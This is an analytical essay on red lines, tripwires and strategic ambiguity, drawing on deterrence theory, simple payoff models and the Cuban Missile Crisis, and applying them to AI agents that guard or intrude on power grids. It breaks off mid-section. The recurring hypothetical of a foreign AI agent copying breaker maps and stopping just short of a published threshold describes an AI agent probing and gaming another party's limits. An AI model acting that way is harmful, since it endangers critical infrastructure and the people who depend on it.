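# Announced Red Lines and Tripwires Between AI Systems, Their Developers and States

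## What red lines, tripwires and strategic ambiguity are

A red line is a statement, made in advance, that a specified action will bring a response. Governments have drawn red lines against invasions, the building of nuclear weapons and the use of chemical weapons. Strategic ambiguity, the opposite policy, means deliberately leaving unclear which action will bring a response or what the response will be. Both policies aim to stop a rival without a fight, but either can lead to one, because a rival may go as close to a precise line as it can or cross a vague one by mistake. Autonomous AI systems, their developers and the states that use or fear them now face the same choice between precision and ambiguity.

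Suppose a government uses an AI agent to guard a power company's network. An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that pursues a task by taking actions on a computer without a person approving each step. The guarding agent detects another agent in the network, and the traces lead to a foreign state. The intruder has copied maintenance records and a map of the circuit breakers but has switched nothing off. The government has said publicly that it will respond to "an attack on the grid", and a person or an AI system must now decide whether this counts as one. Copying the map may be ordinary spying or the last step before a blackout. The guarding agent could record the intrusion and do nothing else, lock the intruder out, alert an official or, if its operators have given it the means, disable the foreign servers the intruder came from. The state that sent the intruder may not know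 which response to expect.

Here, the challenger is the foreign state that may cross a line, and the defender is the government that drew it. In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) use the same terms for the party that makes the opening move in a crisis and the party that has to respond. Neither term implies which side wants to change the existing order.

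### The four parts of a red line

The warning about the grid fixes very little. A complete red line has four parts: the forbidden act, the means of observing a crossing, the response, and the person or system that decides that a crossing has occurred and the response is due. A defender can spell out any one of these and leave the others vague. For the grid, the two styles might look like this:

| Part | Explicit | Vague |
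|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Sending any command to a circuit breaker | "Attacking the grid" |
| Observation | Breaker logs, which an outside laboratory checks | "Our own assessment" |
| Response | Cutting all network traffic from the challenger's state for 30 days | "Serious consequences" |
| Decision | The energy minister, within 24 hours | No one named |

Scholars of red lines have focused mostly on the act and the response. *Crossing the Red Line*, by Robinson, Diehl and Pack, defines red lines as statements that specify actions which may bring punishment. *What Deters and Why*, a study for the US Army by Mazarr, Chan and colleagues (2018), asks whether a defender is clear about what it wants to prevent and what it will do. Past threats have been clear about both, about one more than the other, or about neither. A Cold War threat used as an example in *Credible Commitments*, a text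 from the University of California, San Diego, was explicit about both: if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe, the United States would fight back with everything it had, including nuclear weapons. In 2012 American officials named a precise act by Iran, enriching uranium above 90 percent, but as the Carnegie Endowment (2012) complained, they said of the response only that all options were on the table. In early 2022 officials would not say how much Russian aggression against Ukraine was too much, though they promised "massive" economic consequences for an invasion, according to Altman and Powers (2022) in *When Redlines Fail*. A US envoy left both the act and the response open in 2021 when he warned that Washington would not "sit idly by" if Iran's nuclear programme came "too close for comfort", a remark quoted in *A Redline for Iran?* by Brewer and Miller.

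Vagueness of this kind can be accidental or deliberate. A commentary in The Hill credits President Eisenhower with deliberate vagueness, since he never specified which Chinese moves against Taiwan, or Soviet moves against West Berlin, would trigger which response. According to NSI's *Risk and ambiguity in the Gray Zone* (2017), a defender loses less face when a rival crosses an ambiguous threshold than when it crosses a hard red line. A precise line can also seem to permit whatever it leaves out. The Carnegie Endowment raised this objection to the 90 percent line, which did not cover activities such as work on warhead design.

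How to tell that a red line has been crossed gets less attention than it deserves. Much of the technology for making nuclear or chemical weapons also has civilian uses, so a defender who draws the line early will catch states that don't want a weapon, while drawing it late may let a state nearly finish one before crossing the line. Robinson and colleagues describe this as a persistent difficulty in placing nuclear red lines, and the copied map of the breakers raises the same difficulty. Even when all the facts are known, people may disagree about whether a line was crossed. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, recounts how Reagan-era American policy makers could not agree on a standard for judging Soviet deployments, and so could not agree whether the Soviet Union had crossed a line.

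The remaining question is who decides. A president may decide alone or make the decision depend on others, as Barack Obama did when he called his line on Syria "conditional on international cooperation and law". If the defender wants the United Nations Security Council to authorise force, it needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, so a challenger with a friend on the Council can safely discount the threat. At the power company, a minister, a duty engineer or the guarding agent itself might decide. A challenger would want to know which, because an engineer can telephone someone before acting.

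### Two meanings of "tripwire"

A tripwire is an arrangement in which crossing a line triggers the response or makes it very hard to avoid. The term covers two rather different devices.

In military writing, a tripwire usually means a small force whose loss would commit its owner to fight. The standard example is the American garrison in West Berlin, which could not have beaten the Soviet and East German forces around it. As *Tripped Up About Tripwires* (Poast, Reiter and Hodges, 2021) retells it, the economist Thomas Schelling reasoned that an attack would kill American soldiers and so draw the United States into the war, and that this prospect would deter the attackers. World Politics Review's *Without Consensus, U.S. Red Lines Can’t Force Action* gives the American troops at the border between the two Koreas as another example. Critics of the theory include Reiter and Poast (2021), who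 argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* that such small forces deter little.

In writing about AI, "tripwire" more often means a monitored threshold. Someone measures a quantity or tests for an ability, and a prepared response begins when the result passes a set point. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky 2024) proposes six possible future AI abilities that could justify preparations and commitments in advance. This kind of tripwire can work without anyone dying, but it depends on measuring the right thing.

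The two devices therefore fail differently. A government can lose its garrison and still decline to fight, while a monitored threshold can produce a false trigger, a response set off although no line was crossed. This would happen if the power company's own backup software copied the map of the breakers, and the guarding agent mistook the software for an intruder and struck at foreign servers.

Journalists also use "tripwire" loosely for the red line itself. Gould-Davies, in *Putin Has No Red Lines*, calls a red line "a tripwire for escalation" while arguing that "red line" is a bad metaphor. The terms are worth keeping separate because a government can announce a red line without having anything in place that would force it to respond. It can also set up a tripwire in secret, which may start a war but cannot deter anyone, since no one else knows about it.

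### Deterrence, compellence, credibility and the escalation ladder

Deterrence prevents an action by threatening consequences if someone takes it. Under the American threat over Western Europe, the Soviet army had only to stay where it was, and the Americans could wait. Compellence uses a threat to make another party act, or stop something it has begun. In 1998 Turkey demanded that Syria expel the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, from its territory. Robinson and colleagues note that demands like this tend to carry a deadline, while a deterrent line can stand indefinitely, and that their success is easier to recognise. Others can see whether Syria expels the group, but when an invasion doesn't happen, the threat may have prevented it or nobody may have planned one. Mazarr and colleagues warn that this often stays unknowable even afterwards, so any claim that a red line worked, including the claim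 about Eisenhower, should be treated with care.

One intrusion can turn deterrence into compellence. A warning to keep out of the breaker controls is a deterrent threat. Once a foreign agent is inside, the threat becomes compellent if it demands that the agent be removed by midnight, and the challenger that sent it has to back down publicly to comply.

Credibility is the degree to which others believe that the defender will carry out a threat, and it depends on both capability and will. Obama warned Syria in 2012 against using chemical weapons. The United States was able to strike but did not do so after a large chemical attack in August 2013, and Syria agreed instead to give up its stockpile. Critics took the episode as evidence of weak will, while Mazarr and colleagues cite it to show that a clear commitment can limit the options of the state that makes it. Robinson and colleagues argue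 that a challenger may also discount a threat if carrying it out would be illegal.

Because a party can make a threat without meaning it, defenders look for costly signals, which are statements or acts that a bluffing party would find too damaging. Moving an army to a border is one. Another is making the threat in public, which creates an audience cost, the harm a leader or organisation suffers before its own public if it doesn't carry out the threat. The challenger must believe the threat, but it must also believe that the defender will not punish it if it holds back, since otherwise it has no reason to do so. Beardsley and colleagues describe a conflict between these two aims, in which quick violence makes a defender's threat more believable and its promise of restraint less so, while holding back does the reverse.

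An escalation ladder is a list of possible actions ordered from mild to most destructive. The strategist Herman Kahn drew the best-known one. *Algorithmic Stability*, a report on wargames held in 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, describes a simpler one. A fictional nuclear power begins with a maritime dispute, goes on to missile strikes on an airfield and a naval base, and then hits satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases while threatening to use nuclear weapons. Inadvertent escalation happens when a party does something it did not expect others to see as crossing a line. For example, the state behind the intruder might consider copying maps routine espionage, while the defender sees it as preparation for war.

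Some challengers understand the line and work around it. Those who use salami tactics advance in steps that each stop just short of provoking a response. A RAND study describes Russia, China and Iran using measures short of war to stretch American thresholds this way. Other challengers take what they want in one move, at a place the line does not clearly cover. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, collected the cases since 1918 in which a state seized land outright, and found that two-thirds of them targeted a geographical gray area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries.

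### Who draws lines against whom

AI agents, the developers that build them, and states can all draw or cross these lines. The oldest lines are between states, and a state can use one to protect its power grid or to threaten a rival's AI project. A state can also warn a developer that it will block the release of a dangerous model. A developer can warn its own agents that it will shut them down for a certain act, and warn customers that it will cut them off for misuse. Two agents that trade or negotiate with each other may each have a rule for responding to the other's moves. When a state threatens a foreign agent, the threat is normally meant for the government or company behind it, because the agent may never receive the message or may not change its behaviour if it does.

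One event can involve several of these lines. If the intruder at the power company runs on a commercial model, the foreign state may have crossed another state's line and broken the developer's rules with a single command.

People often use "red line" for a limit that a party places on itself as well, though such a limit isn't meant to deter a rival. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the form these limits take among AI developers. If a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not. For example, if a model could walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure that consumers could not easily get that help from it. The developer measures the model's capabilities, decides what the result means and bears the losses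 from stopping, so the pressure to keep the promise has to come from an audience cost or from a regulator. Regulators could in principle enforce commitments of this form, which would turn a company's promise into a line that the state sets against the company.

### What may be different when software is involved

Almost everything above comes from crises between people. There are four ways software may change how red lines, tripwires and strategic ambiguity work, and the direction of each change is an open question.

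Speed is one difficulty. Beardsley and colleagues note some indication that crises are most volatile in their early stages, because the parties do not yet know each other's lines or how the other will interpret their acts. Two AI agents could pass through that stage before an official has opened the first alert. An incident channel, an agreed way to warn another party about a dangerous event, would then come too late unless it worked at a similar pace. The CSIS games offer a little reassurance. Twenty-nine players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, responded to a fictional crisis. One group knew how far the rival had built AI into its security apparatus and the other did not, and their choices in the opening round showed no statistically significant difference. But people made every decision, the AI existed only in an intelligence briefing, and so small a sample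 could have missed all but a large effect. Some players did worry that the rival's automated warning systems might mistake extra surveillance flights for deliberate escalation. CSIS replies that no senior leader is likely to hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. That may well be right, but the difficulty would arise even if a government handed over only the first few minutes.

If fifty power companies use the same AI agent to guard their systems, all fifty copies may mistake the same harmless program for an attack within a minute of each other. The state on the receiving end of their responses would see what looks like a coordinated strike. But a rival can also study a model in advance if it behaves the same way everywhere. It is unclear whether this uniformity makes agents easier to predict or mostly multiplies their mistakes.

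Deterrence works on someone who chooses, so acts that nobody ordered are harder to fit into the theory. Schelling wrote that a threat cannot work on an opponent who cannot hear it, cannot understand it or "cannot control himself". An agent that entered the power company's systems while pursuing some other goal could put its own government in that last position. States already face a similar problem with armed proxies, because, as NSI observes, it is hard to tell how far the sponsor directed a particular act. A defender that holds the sponsor responsible anyway may punish a state for an accident, but if it does not, every later challenger will claim that its own act was accidental.

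Finally, a government can publish the exact rule that its software follows, down to the code, but it cannot open its cabinet's reasoning about an attack on the grid to the same inspection. A challenger able to verify that the agent guarding the grid really ran on the published rule would not have to guess at the defender's will. The challenger would also learn how far it could go. An intruder whose operators had read the rule in the explicit column above could copy every map in the network and stop before sending its first command to a breaker.

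## When a clear line lowers the risk of a clash, and when ambiguity does

If a defender publishes an exact red line, an intruder can stop just short of it, avoiding a clash but still taking maps of the network. A vague warning might keep the intruder out altogether, or it might lead its operators into a clash by mistake. The outcome depends mainly on how much the operators would lose in a clash and whether they believe the defender's announcements.

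### The argument for announcing the line

Thomas Schelling explained the value of commitment with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, only the other can avoid the crash, and he will presumably swerve. A defender that announces a red line and makes it hard for itself to back down hopes to put the challenger in that second driver's position. The tactic fails if the second driver doesn't see the wheel thrown out, or has just thrown out his own.

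The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave a different reason for clarity. He asked why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have divided. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting. Each can expect 30 from the war, so both would do better with any division that gives each side more than 30. Fearon found two reasons rational states could still fail to reach such a bargain. They may be unable to commit to keeping it. Or each side may have private information about what it can do and what it would fight for, and a reason to exaggerate both. A red line that the rival believes would reveal some of this information.

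There is some historical evidence that clear commitments help deter attacks. Mazarr and colleagues examined 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to deter an attack on another country, and found no failure in which it had been entirely clear about its interests and intentions. But the clear statements themselves may have added little, because the United States is likely to be clearest about the countries it cares about most, and it usually backed its words with alliances, exercises and troops. The study also lists cases in which deterrence held although the American commitment was vague.

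### The argument for leaving it unclear

Schelling also made the best-known argument for ambiguity. Some threats would do so much harm to the side carrying them out that nobody believes them. Suppose a piece of ground is worth 0.4 to the challenger and 0.6 to the defender, and each would lose 10 in a war. The defender can't credibly threaten certain war over ground worth only 0.6 to it. It can credibly threaten to do something that carries a 5 percent risk of war, such as sending warships into crowded waters, because its expected loss is only 0.5. The challenger's expected loss is also 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 it hoped to gain. Schelling called this the threat that leaves something to chance. It deters only because the danger is real, so it will sometimes lead to war.

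A vague line gives the challenger no exact limit to walk up to, and it leaves the defender free to decide later that a crossing isn't worth a fight. Leaders seem to value this freedom. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) cites an older study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat that bound a previously uncommitted leader. Warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" were far more common. Leaders who issued a clear ultimatum had almost always already decided to fight. A vague threat also lets a leader find out how much risk the other side will run before promising anything. Snyder and Borghard think unnecessary wars would be far more frequent if leaders followed Schelling's advice and committed themselves earlier.

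Some advocates want to combine clarity with ambiguity. *Blocking the Breakout*, a paper from the Washington advocacy group JINSA, recommended a "firm but not overly precise red line" against an Iranian bomb, provided the United States had first built a record of military action against Iranian provocations.

American policy on Taiwan is the standard example of strategic ambiguity. China claims the island. After the United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan, it kept selling Taiwan weapons but for decades declined to commit formally to fighting for it. The possibility of American intervention discourages China from invading, and the lack of a guarantee discourages Taiwan from formally declaring independence, which might provoke an invasion. A firm promise to fight would do more to deter China but less to restrain Taiwan. Fearon warned that a hawkish ally might treat a threat as a blank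 check, and Mazarr and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to deter an aggressive major power while holding back an ally.

Ambiguity is risky because each audience may hear what it wants to hear. Beijing could conclude that the United States will stay out while Taipei concludes that it will intervene, so the same statement would encourage both. The United States could instead publish a conditional promise to fight unless Taiwan had started the crisis, but it would then have to judge, during the crisis, who had started it.

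### A model with two possible thresholds

A small model helps separate the cases where a clear line works from those where ambiguity does. The challenger takes an amount x of something, such as land or access to a network, and could want at most 0.8. The defender fights only if x exceeds its real threshold, which is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. Only the defender knows which it is. The challenger gains x, and also loses L if there is a clash.

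Suppose first that the defender publishes its threshold and the challenger believes it. The challenger then pushes exactly to the threshold, and no clash occurs. It takes 0.4 half the time and 0.8 half the time, or 0.6 on average.

If the defender instead hides the threshold, the challenger can stop at 0.4, which is always safe, or push to 0.8 and clash half the time. Stopping anywhere in between carries the same risk as pushing to 0.8, for a smaller gain. Pushing to 0.8 is worth 0.8 − 0.5L on average, which is more than 0.4 only if L is below 0.8. If L is 1, pushing is worth 0.3, so the challenger stops at 0.4. If L is 0.5, it is worth 0.55, so the challenger pushes on.

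A published line can also fail to deter. A challenger that knows the threshold is 0.4 can still cross it on purpose for a payoff of 0.8 − L, which exceeds 0.4 whenever L is below 0.4.

| Cost of a clash to the challenger | Threshold published and believed | Threshold hidden |
|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | Takes 0.6 on average, no clash | Takes 0.4, no clash |
| L = 0.5 | Takes 0.6 on average, no clash | Takes 0.8, clash half the time |
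| L = 0.3 | Takes 0.8, clash half the time | Takes 0.8, clash half the time |

In this model, clarity lowers the risk of a clash only when L is between 0.4 and 0.8. Above 0.8, the challenger is too afraid to explore, and a defender that publishes its threshold gives away an extra 0.2 on average without becoming safer. Below 0.4, the challenger will accept a clash whatever the defender says, so the defender needs a heavier response rather than a better announcement. A threat of war between nuclear powers probably belongs at the top of the table if the challenger takes it seriously, while cutting an intruder's network traffic for 30 days may well belong at the bottom.

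The result also depends on the even odds. If the challenger thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the threshold is 0.4, a hidden line stops it only when L exceeds 4. Ambiguity is therefore a poor deterrent for a defender that others already consider soft.

### Why the challenger may not believe the announcement

So far the challenger has believed whatever the defender published. But if the defender loses whatever the challenger gains, a defender whose real threshold is 0.8 has a reason to lie. It loses 0.8 if it admits its threshold, but only 0.4 if it claims 0.4 and the challenger believes it. Both kinds of defender will therefore claim 0.4, and the challenger learns nothing from the claim. With L at 0.5, the challenger pushes to 0.8 as before, and half the time it clashes with a defender whose threshold really is 0.4, because it cannot distinguish that defender's honest claim from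 a bluff.

The defender has to send a costly signal to inform the challenger. Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. A leader can sink costs by incurring them at the start, for instance by mobilising troops, or tie their own hands by risking an audience cost later.

In the model, a defender can show that its line is real by sinking costs. A successful bluff saves the soft defender 0.4, so it will not spend more than 0.4 on one. The defender whose threshold really is 0.4 saves the same 0.4 and also avoids a clash, so it may be willing to spend more. If the challenger sees a defender spend 0.5 on mobilisation, it can infer that the line is real and stop at it.

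Tying hands works by making it worse to back down later. The soft defender loses nothing if the challenger believes its claim, so the prospect of an audience cost does not by itself rule out a bluff. But if backing down in public would now hurt the defender more than fighting, a defender that would once have tolerated 0.8 will fight at 0.4, so making the false claim in public has made it true. The danger is that both sides may do this before either learns how determined the other is, and then fight over something that neither thought worth a war. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does.

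The political scientist Branislav Slantchev points out that mobilising an army costs money immediately and also changes what its owner will want to do later. Real military moves usually do both. In *Military Threats*, he argues that such moves can coerce a rival at a lower risk of war than other kinds of threat, but only if the forces could make a difference in a fight. This is a problem for anyone who relies on small tripwire garrisons, because token forces do not meet that condition.

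Laboratory evidence suggests that costly signals do not always persuade the people who receive them. Kai Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* reports three controlled experiments that assigned some players a strong reason to stand firm. Those players were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but their opponents did not give way as the players expected. In later experiments, Quek (2020) compared four kinds of cost. All four could make a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only what he calls reducible costs did so when it was low. The sender pays these costs at once but can partly recover them later. A bomb shelter is an example, because the money spent on it is wasted unless war comes.

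Noam Reich goes further and disputes the theory itself. He argues that a determined state won't bother with sunk costs or audience costs, so its rival may take elaborate signalling as a sign of hesitation.

If outsiders could verify the published rule that a guarding agent follows, and nobody could quietly change that rule in a crisis, the defender might not have to signal its resolve in other ways.

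### The dispute over audience costs

Much of this depends on whether leaders suffer politically for making empty threats. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who stays in despite this reveals something about how much the issue matters to them. Fearon concluded that leaders who answer to a domestic public, above all in democracies, should find it easier to make their threats believed.

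Michael Tomz tested the first step of this argument in 2007 with survey experiments. He described an international crisis to American respondents and varied what the president did. Respondents were harsher on a president who threatened force and then backed down than on one who had stayed out from the start. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger objected in 2016 that this comparison is "double-barreled", as the course notes *Audience costs* put it. The president who backs down has both made a threat and broken his word, and some respondents may dislike him for making the threat at all.

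Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises after 1945, including Suez in 1956 and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any evidence of them. Leaders avoided threats that would bind them. Voters cared more about whether a policy was sensible than about whether it matched an earlier speech, and those who worried about national honour did so whether or not the leader had made a threat. The authoritarian governments that received the threats did not think about domestic audiences as the theory requires. In the few cases where audience costs played some part, the public was already hawkish before the leader said anything.

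The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar verdict in 2012. He examined crises that ended without war and involved great powers, at least one of them a democracy. According to Slantchev's published reply, Trachtenberg found that opponents ignored leaders' public commitments when leaders did make them, and that other factors explained the outcomes better. Slantchev answers that part of the critique targets a claim about democracies that the theory doesn't make.

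A more basic problem with looking for audience costs in history is that, if the costs are large, sensible leaders will not make threats they might have to abandon, so nobody gets to see the public punish them. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* tries to get around this by estimating each country's audience costs from its behaviour in disputes. It reports that higher costs encourage a country to start disputes, because it expects its opponent to back down, but discourage others from starting disputes with it. The second effect is larger, so higher audience costs would mean more peace overall. This result depends on the model used for the estimates, and it is hard to reconcile with how little evidence of audience costs Snyder and Borghard found in records of actual decisions.

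Even critics of the theory can agree that a public cannot hold a leader to a vague threat. A leader who warned of "consequences" can say afterwards that the threat did not cover the act in question, or that a response such as an Olympic boycott fulfilled it. Vagueness leaves a defender free to back down, but it also makes the threat much less believable.

None of these experiments compares an explicit threat with a vague one. Tomz compared a threat with no threat, and Quek varied the cost of a signal. Evidence for the direct comparison still comes from historical cases, such as the 39 that Mazarr and colleagues collected. In those cases, clear threats tend to accompany strong commitments, so their effects are hard to separate.

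### When the defender measures wrongly

A challenger that believes and respects a published line can still set off a response, because the defender has to measure how far the challenger has gone and can get it wrong. Suppose each reading has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the challenger is 0.05 below the line, a single reading has a 15.9 percent chance of putting it over, and the chance of at least one false trigger in ten independent readings is about 82 percent. If the challenger is 0.15 below the line, those risks fall to about 0.13 percent and 1.3 percent.

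Whether the challenger will keep that distance depends on how often it expects the defender to look. Take a line at 0.4 and L at 0.5. With one reading, the close position is worth 0.35 minus about 0.08, or 0.27, while the distant one is worth 0.25, so the challenger stands close and accepts a fairly large chance of an accident. If it has to hold its position through ten readings, and the first false trigger ends the matter, the close position is worth less than nothing and the distant one about 0.24. An agent that guards a network and takes a reading every second gets through ten in ten seconds. (Errors from a single faulty sensor would not be independent, though. A sensor that always reads too high may cause a false trigger on the first reading.)

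The defender can reduce the risk of a clash by waiting to take more readings. Averaging four independent readings halves the error, which cuts the risk for a challenger 0.05 below the line from 15.9 to 2.3 percent. The defender can also publish a line at 0.4 but respond only to readings above 0.5. This protects a challenger at 0.35 very well until the challenger learns about the allowance, which makes 0.5 the real line.

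### How challengers get around a line

In the model, the line is a number and the challenger can only stop before it or cross it, but real lines have gaps. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, describes a robber with a gun who meets a man holding a wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take the wallet, or threaten him until he hands it over. He can also use a fait accompli, which means grabbing the wallet and betting that the man will not attack him to get it back.

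Altman identifies four weaknesses in red lines that invite it. A line can be arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete.

An arbitrary line is hard to hold because it doesn't fall at a natural break. Schelling, quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, made this point about nuclear weapons. Both sides can recognise "no nuclear weapons" as a limit, whereas a limit of ten raises the question of why not eleven. He thought rivers and national borders made good limits for the same reason. A ban on commands to the circuit breakers is a natural limit in this sense, unlike a cap of twenty intrusions a month.

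An imprecise red line, such as one against "attacking the grid", leaves doubt about which acts count. A defender may deliberately leave the forbidden act ambiguous to keep challengers at a distance, but challengers can also exploit that doubt. A red line is unverifiable when the defender cannot observe or prove the forbidden act. In 2014, for example, Russia sent soldiers without insignia into Crimea, which made it harder to establish immediately whose troops had crossed the border.

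An incomplete line clearly rules out one route but leaves another open. For example, a ban on extracting plutonium does not stop a state from enriching uranium. The Berlin crisis of 1948 shows that a defender can use such gaps too. The Soviet Union closed the land routes to the western half of the city without attacking anyone. The Western powers then flew supplies over the blockade, and Moscow could not have stopped the flights without shooting first.

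Salami tactics exploit arbitrary and imprecise lines. If a defender reacts only to a single step larger than a tenth of what is in dispute, a patient challenger can take eight tenths in eight steps. No single step is worth a war, and each one makes the next look normal. The defender may make this easier by moving its own line. JTA's *Israel’s ever-shifting red lines, and what’s missing from the Iran debate* recounts how Graham Allison, a former Pentagon official, traced Israel's warnings about Iran's nuclear programme over two decades and found that Israel replaced each line Iran crossed with one further on. The first line forbade converting uranium, the next producing low-enriched uranium, and the next stockpiling it. Allison thought this had undermined Israel's credibility.

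States have rarely taken territory piece by piece in peacetime, with only a few cases since 1918. Challengers more often seize one small piece and stop. Altman's newer data cover 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, and according to Dartmouth's Dickey Center, these small seizures are now the predominant form. Miscalculated ones have set off many of the wars since 1945.

Altman writes that "a clear declaratory policy is no panacea," and he often prefers a tripwire force on the spot, though Reiter and Poast dispute the value of such forces. He lists Kinmen and Matsu, which Taiwan holds just off the Chinese coast, among the places China might seize without invading Taiwan itself. An American promise to defend "Taiwan" would leave unclear whether it covered Kinmen and Matsu. If the promise named them, it would commit the United States to fight over very small places, and Beijing would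 have reason to doubt it. By Altman's count in 2018, states had seized islands 36 times since 1918, and no third party had fired a shot to defend the victim.

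## The Cuban Missile Crisis: declared lines, vague lines and a warning that did not arrive

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, about 90 miles from Florida. President John F. Kennedy demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles, and the US Navy blockaded the island. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba. Duck of Minerva's *On the Legitimating Effects of Brinksmanship* (2022) recounts that he also secretly promised to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

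Declassified records from both sides make it possible to follow eleven red lines through the crisis. These five, and one plan that Washington kept to itself, mattered most here:

| Line | Precision | Crossed? | Enforced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, September: no "offensive" missiles in Cuba | Act fairly clear, response vague | Yes | By blockade, not attack |
| US, September: no organised Soviet combat force in Cuba | Both vague | Yes, by about 41,000 troops | No |
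| US, 22 October: no nuclear missile launched from Cuba | Both clear | No | Never tested |
| US, 22 October: no ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba | Both clear | No, once in force | Selectively |
| Soviet Union, 24 October: no stopping of Soviet ships | Both clear | No | Never tested |
| US, 23 October, private plan: no shooting down of spy planes | Clear, but not announced | Yes | No |

### The September warnings

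American spy planes found a Soviet build-up in Cuba in August, according to the chronology in *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014). On 4 September Kennedy said that the United States had no evidence of an organised Soviet combat force or of "offensive ground-to-ground missiles" in Cuba. If it were otherwise, he said, "the gravest issues would arise." On 13 September he said that if Cuba became a significant offensive base for the Soviet Union, the United States would do "whatever must be done" to protect itself.

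These warnings came too late to influence the Soviet leadership's decision in May to send the missiles, the first of which reached Cuba in the second week of September. Khrushchev could still have turned the remaining ships around, but Soviet documents show that within days of the first warning he agreed to send short-range nuclear rockets as well.

Kennedy probably didn't expect to have to act on his words. Theodore Sorensen, his speechwriter, later suggested that the president had drawn the line where he thought the Soviets would not go, and might have drawn it elsewhere if he had known about the missiles. On 16 October, after seeing the photographs, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said in September that "we don't care". Since he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would now increase the danger. *CMC at 60* (Hellman, 2022) observes that both leaders drew lines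 in the month before the crisis that later limited their options. Khrushchev's government had warned on 11 September that an attack on Cuba would not go unpunished.

The two governments also disagreed about what "offensive" meant. Kennedy meant weapons that could strike the United States from Cuba. The Soviet government judged weapons by their owner's purpose. Its statement of 11 September described the weapons for Cuba as purely defensive, and in a letter of 26 October Khrushchev argued that a cannon is defensive or offensive depending on how its owner uses it.

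The wording probably did not mislead Moscow, though. The Soviet Union shipped the missiles in secret and denied that they were there, which makes little sense if it thought Kennedy's line allowed them. The ambiguity gave Khrushchev an argument to use after the Americans found the missiles. It also prolonged the dispute, because the two sides then had to settle which weapons the Soviet Union would take home. Khrushchev did not agree to remove his light bombers until 20 November. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, notes in its chronology that the head of the US Navy worried because the list left out submarines.

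Washington never enforced its line against Soviet combat troops, whose number it had underestimated several times over. Most of them did leave eventually, but mainly because relations between Moscow and the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, had soured. Washington got the missiles removed even though it left this line unenforced.

Kennedy benefited more from being vague about his response than from being vague about what he forbade. His advisers spent six days weighing an air strike, an invasion and a blockade. *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, a chapter on coercive diplomacy, recounts that intelligence specialists expected the missiles to be ready to fire in about ten days, and that Kennedy decided early to use the available time. If he had promised in September to bomb any missile site, choosing a blockade in October would have looked like a retreat.

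### The missile threat and the blockade

On 22 October Kennedy revealed the missiles in a televised speech. He said the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any nation in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, requiring "a full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. Schelling, quoted in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff*, calls this a declaration of "automaticity". Under this policy, Moscow could not escape responsibility by blaming a launch on the Cubans or a disobedient officer.

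Nobody launched a missile, but that doesn't show the threat worked. Nobody can know whether Kennedy would have answered a single missile with a full nuclear attack. The statement also did not clearly cover nuclear weapons fired at American troops on a Cuban beach, although MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 16-28 1962* notes that forces on both sides had tactical nuclear weapons.

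The same speech announced the blockade, which Kennedy called a "quarantine" because a blockade is traditionally an act of war. The Navy would turn back any ship carrying offensive weapons to Cuba, starting on the morning of 24 October. This line was much more precise than the September warnings, but it did nothing about the missiles already on the island. The blockade let Kennedy act without firing first. Altman, whose thesis uses the crisis as one of its two case studies, sees such moves as typical. He argues that states in a crisis look for ways to gain ground without openly attacking, as well as trying to prove that they are willing to fight.

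*Who will blink first?* (Freedman, 2026) reports that Moscow ordered its ships to stay clear almost as soon as it learned of the blockade. The announcement therefore worked quickly, but the White House did not know this and for a while prepared to confront ships that had already changed course. In the popular story, the ships steamed towards the line on 24 October and turned away at the last moment. Secretary of State Dean Rusk remarked that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and the Soviet side had blinked. One Soviet freighter carrying nuclear warheads had hurried into a Cuban port the day before the blockade took effect.

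Kennedy enforced the line selectively. The Navy let through a Soviet tanker and an East German passenger ship, and on 26 October it boarded the Marucla, a Lebanese-registered freighter under Soviet charter. According to the Archive's chronology, Khrushchev had told the American businessman William Knox on 24 October that Soviet submarines would attack any American ship that stopped a Soviet one. By boarding a Lebanese ship, Kennedy could show that the blockade was real without crossing Khrushchev's line.

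### The spy plane and the reprisal that Kennedy held back

Kennedy said in his speech that surveillance flights over Cuba would continue, but he did not say what would happen if someone shot at them. The next day he and his advisers agreed privately that if a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 spy plane, the air force would attack the site that had fired it.

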